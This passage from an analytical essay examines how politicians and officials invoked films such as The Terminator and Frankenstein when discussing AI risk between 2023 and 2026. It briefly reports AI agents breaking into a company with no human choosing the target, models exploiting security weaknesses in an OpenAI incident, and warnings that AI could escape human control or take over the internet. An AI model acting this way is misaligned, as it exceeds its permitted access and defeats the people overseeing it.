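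Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thought the incident showed less than people supposed. Interviewed by Golding in *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, he blamed a failure in OpenAI's security and said the models had exploited weaknesses because they were told to. He added that current models only react to the tasks people give them and aren't plotting to destroy humanity. This is a good answer to fears of Skynet's awakening, but a weaker one to the researchers' argument, which doesn't require a machine to have ideas of its own.

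The nickname came from the public and the press. The only officials the article describes using the film's vocabulary are military officials discussing autonomous weapons. Its main example is General Selva's 2016 remark about a "Terminator conundrum".

### Trump's marching robots

The most prominent official reactions came in September, after a series of warnings from inside the industry. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said that AI could kill everyone. *Minister says AI risks will be assessed after warning* (Burne, 2026) reports that the Irish minister Peter Burke said on September 11 that the risks must be assessed. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

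Trump replied on September 14 in several social media posts. Gulf News' *Calls grow in Washington to treat AI risks like nuclear weapons controls* quotes the best-known one, in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He wrote that this hoax was wilder than the investigation of his links to Russia or "the Global Warming Scam", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

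Trump didn't name a film, but the robots in his post look like something from one. He wrote about them instead of addressing Amodei's argument, which was about software spreading through computer networks. A reader who knew only the post would not know this, and would easily agree that robots were not about to march into Chicago.

Trump's post differs slightly from the giggle factor. People who laugh at a far-fetched danger usually think that whoever raised it is naive, but Trump accused those warning about AI of dishonesty. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026) reports that he also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". This is closer to Michael Crichton's *State of Fear*, in which the people who warn of a disaster are faking it. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, similarly described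 the fears that week as the belief of a "doomsday cult".

Coxon had made this kind of reply easier. He admitted that it was very hard to convey specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone, and that he needed to work on it, according to Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te”*, a Romanian article based on reporting by *The Guardian*. If an expert gives a probability of disaster without explaining how it would happen, listeners have to imagine that themselves, and they may draw on *The Terminator*, which most of them have seen.

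Trump's post probably didn't persuade many people who weren't already on his side. Golding cites University of Maryland polls in which 80 percent of Americans, including 79 percent of Republicans, supported a federal agency to oversee new AI programs. The polls covered regulation, not extinction, so a person could agree with Trump about the robots and still want the agency. In the Senate, Rand Paul blocked a proposal by his fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required safeguards against AI catastrophes. Paul argued, without invoking a film, that Congress might set the technology back decades by acting before understanding it.

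### Vance on Frankenstein and Skynet

Vance was more careful than Trump. In an interview on September 14, he said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life as Skynet does, according to *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026), which cites the *New York Post*. He was much more worried about a steady loss of privacy than about robots killing people. He also distrusted AI companies that asked for regulation, because the rules they wanted might protect them from antitrust law. This last point is a real argument that doesn't rely on fiction, and it is a reason to examine the companies' proposals closely, though a company can want protection from competitors and also be right about the danger.

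On the *All-In* podcast the same week, Vance drew on a much older story, *Frankenstein*. NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* quotes his advice to the companies: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If it was too late for that, he said, they should build defenses and share them with businesses that needed protection from hackers. His comparison treated the danger as something that might be real, and he used it to argue that the companies, not the government, were responsible for it. Digi24 saw his willingness to take the risk seriously as a break with Trump.

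On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, though nobody can enforce these promises in court. According to the Indian news agency IANS, Vance said after the meeting that many Americans hear about AI and think, "Oh my God, this is Skynet," and imagine terminators taking over the country's nuclear weapons and robots running around killing people. "That's just not gonna happen," he said.

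He then said that careless developers might release products that hurt people. He called hacking "the most obvious negative use case" of the leading models so far. He considered the Skynet version of the danger silly, but he thought the government and companies should deal with these risks.

Vance's two categories, killer robots and criminals using AI as a tool, leave out AI agents that break into systems on their own. Amodei had warned about this possibility, and in July the agents had broken into a company with no human hacker choosing the target. Vance had also read *AI 2027*, so he knew a version of the argument that didn't depend on an army of metal skeletons. He may have chosen Skynet because he was talking about what ordinary Americans fear, but he left the stronger version unanswered.

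Trump signed an accord meant to address some of the fears two weeks after calling them a hoax, so his ridicule evidently didn't prevent all action. It may have influenced the choice of a voluntary agreement, since a law would have been harder to reconcile with calling the fears a hoax. But Trump and Vance had both opposed heavy regulation on economic grounds long before September.

### British ministers without the film

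In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, also said in his annual speech on threats to Britain that he wasn't forecasting Hollywood scenarios, according to Radio Azadi's *رییس استخبارات بریتانیا از "تهدید امنیتی" هوش مصنوعی هشدار داد* (2025). He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of exaggeration and scaremongering. He then said that MI5 needed to think seriously about AI systems that might escape human control, and that it would be reckless to ignore the harm they could do. McCallum mentioned Hollywood so that he could raise the danger without seeming alarmist, whereas Vance used the films to close off part of the subject.

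A year later Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still wary of sounding too gloomy. PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (October 1, 2026) reports that he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism". Vance had also complained of "doomerism" two days earlier. The word can work much like a reference to Skynet, since it describes worried people's mood and leaves out their reasons.

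Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a much stronger warning on November 30 to Parliament's Liaison Committee, whose MPs question the prime minister. He read them parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI. The institute believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* adds that the letter reported no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It also said that AI building better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

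Burnham also reported that hackers had attacked the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, and said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that they had used AI tools. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, he told MPs that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Burnham proposed an international agreement on four principles, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham wanted the G20 to agree to the principles in Manchester in November 2027. He also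 announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

The remarks quoted in news reports of his appearance do not refer to any film. He added that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist, much as Sunak had in 2023. Ministers apparently still feel they have to apologize slightly for raising the subject, though they no longer need to mention robots when doing so.

Two days later Times Radio asked Narayan about an expert who had said that the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. He replied, "I'm incredibly worried about it," according to Lynch's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. He immediately turned to what he called the most chronic risk, that Britain would depend on technology built elsewhere, and spent longer on it. His answer is still very different from a complaint about doomerism, though a minister can believe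 both that extinction is a serious worry and that some colleagues talk about nothing else.

In 2023, Times Radio described the same danger to Donelan as "the Terminator scenario". By 2026, it could present the danger to a minister as an expert's opinion. Headlines changed similarly. *The Independent* and McElroy's newspaper both referred to the film in their 2023 headlines, while Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026) and Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) did not. These are only a few examples, and Golding's article about Trump that autumn had *Terminator* in its headline.

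### Who brings up the story, and why

| Date | Speaker | Story | Who raised it | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Reed, about Biden | *Dead Reckoning* | Reed | Illustrated a worry Biden already had |
| November 2023 | Donelan and Sunak | *The Terminator* | Interviewers | Opened the subject |
| May 2025 | Vance | *AI 2027* | Vance | Gave him a scenario to worry about |
| October 2025 | McCallum | Hollywood in general | McCallum | Marked off a version to reject, then opened the subject |
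| September 14, 2026 | Trump | Marching robots, no title | Trump | Replaced the argument he was answering |
| Mid-September 2026 | Vance | *Frankenstein* | Vance | Put the responsibility on the companies |
| September 29, 2026 | Vance | *The Terminator* | Vance | Marked off a version to reject |
| November 30, 2026 | Burnham | None reported | | |
| December 2, 2026 | Narayan | None reported | | |

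In 2023 journalists brought up *The Terminator* and ministers had to respond. In the later statements it was mostly officials who brought up films, usually to say that they didn't believe in the scenarios. Mentioning a well-known film lets officials reject a scenario without explaining it, but also makes it easy to reject too much. McCallum avoided that by going on to describe the danger he did take seriously, and Vance only partly did.

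### Incidents, warnings or films

Fiction did more to supply the words for the debate about AI than to start it. *The Terminator* can't explain why officials' attention to AI rose in 2023 and again in 2026, because the film was equally famous in the years when their attention was low. *Dead Reckoning* was new, but Biden's interest in AI predated it.

Expert warnings fit the timing better. Sunak compared AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war five months after the statement that made the comparison famous. In September 2026, Burke and Trump reacted within days to warnings from Coxon and Amodei, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the effect of the warnings can't be completely separated from that of the incidents, because the experts could point to the incidents, and a warning about agents escaping human control is easier to believe after some agents have done it.

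They are hardest to separate in Burnham's case, because the letter arrived within days of the attack on the pensions department. His proposals suggest that the letter may have influenced him more. Most of them concern keeping control of AI systems and checking the companies that build them, as the letter did. If the attack had been the main cause, he might have concentrated on protecting government computers. The attack may have made MPs listen more closely.

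Sunak's government set up the institute in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, as the AI Safety Institute. One result of the attention in 2023 was therefore an organization that could explain the danger to a later prime minister in technical language and state the uncertainty, whether or not films had influenced him. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press.

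Public statements are a biased guide to what officials have in mind. A prime minister asking other governments for an agreement has good reason to cite his scientists rather than a film. Hancock talked about *Contagion* only after the vaccines had succeeded. A transcript would not show whether Burnham thought of Skynet as he read the letter.

He also acknowledged a different influence, telling the committee that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet when he took office in July and hadn't been convinced that one was needed. By November he was "extremely relieved" that he had, and he credited Narayan with greatly improving everyone's understanding of the issues in a few months.
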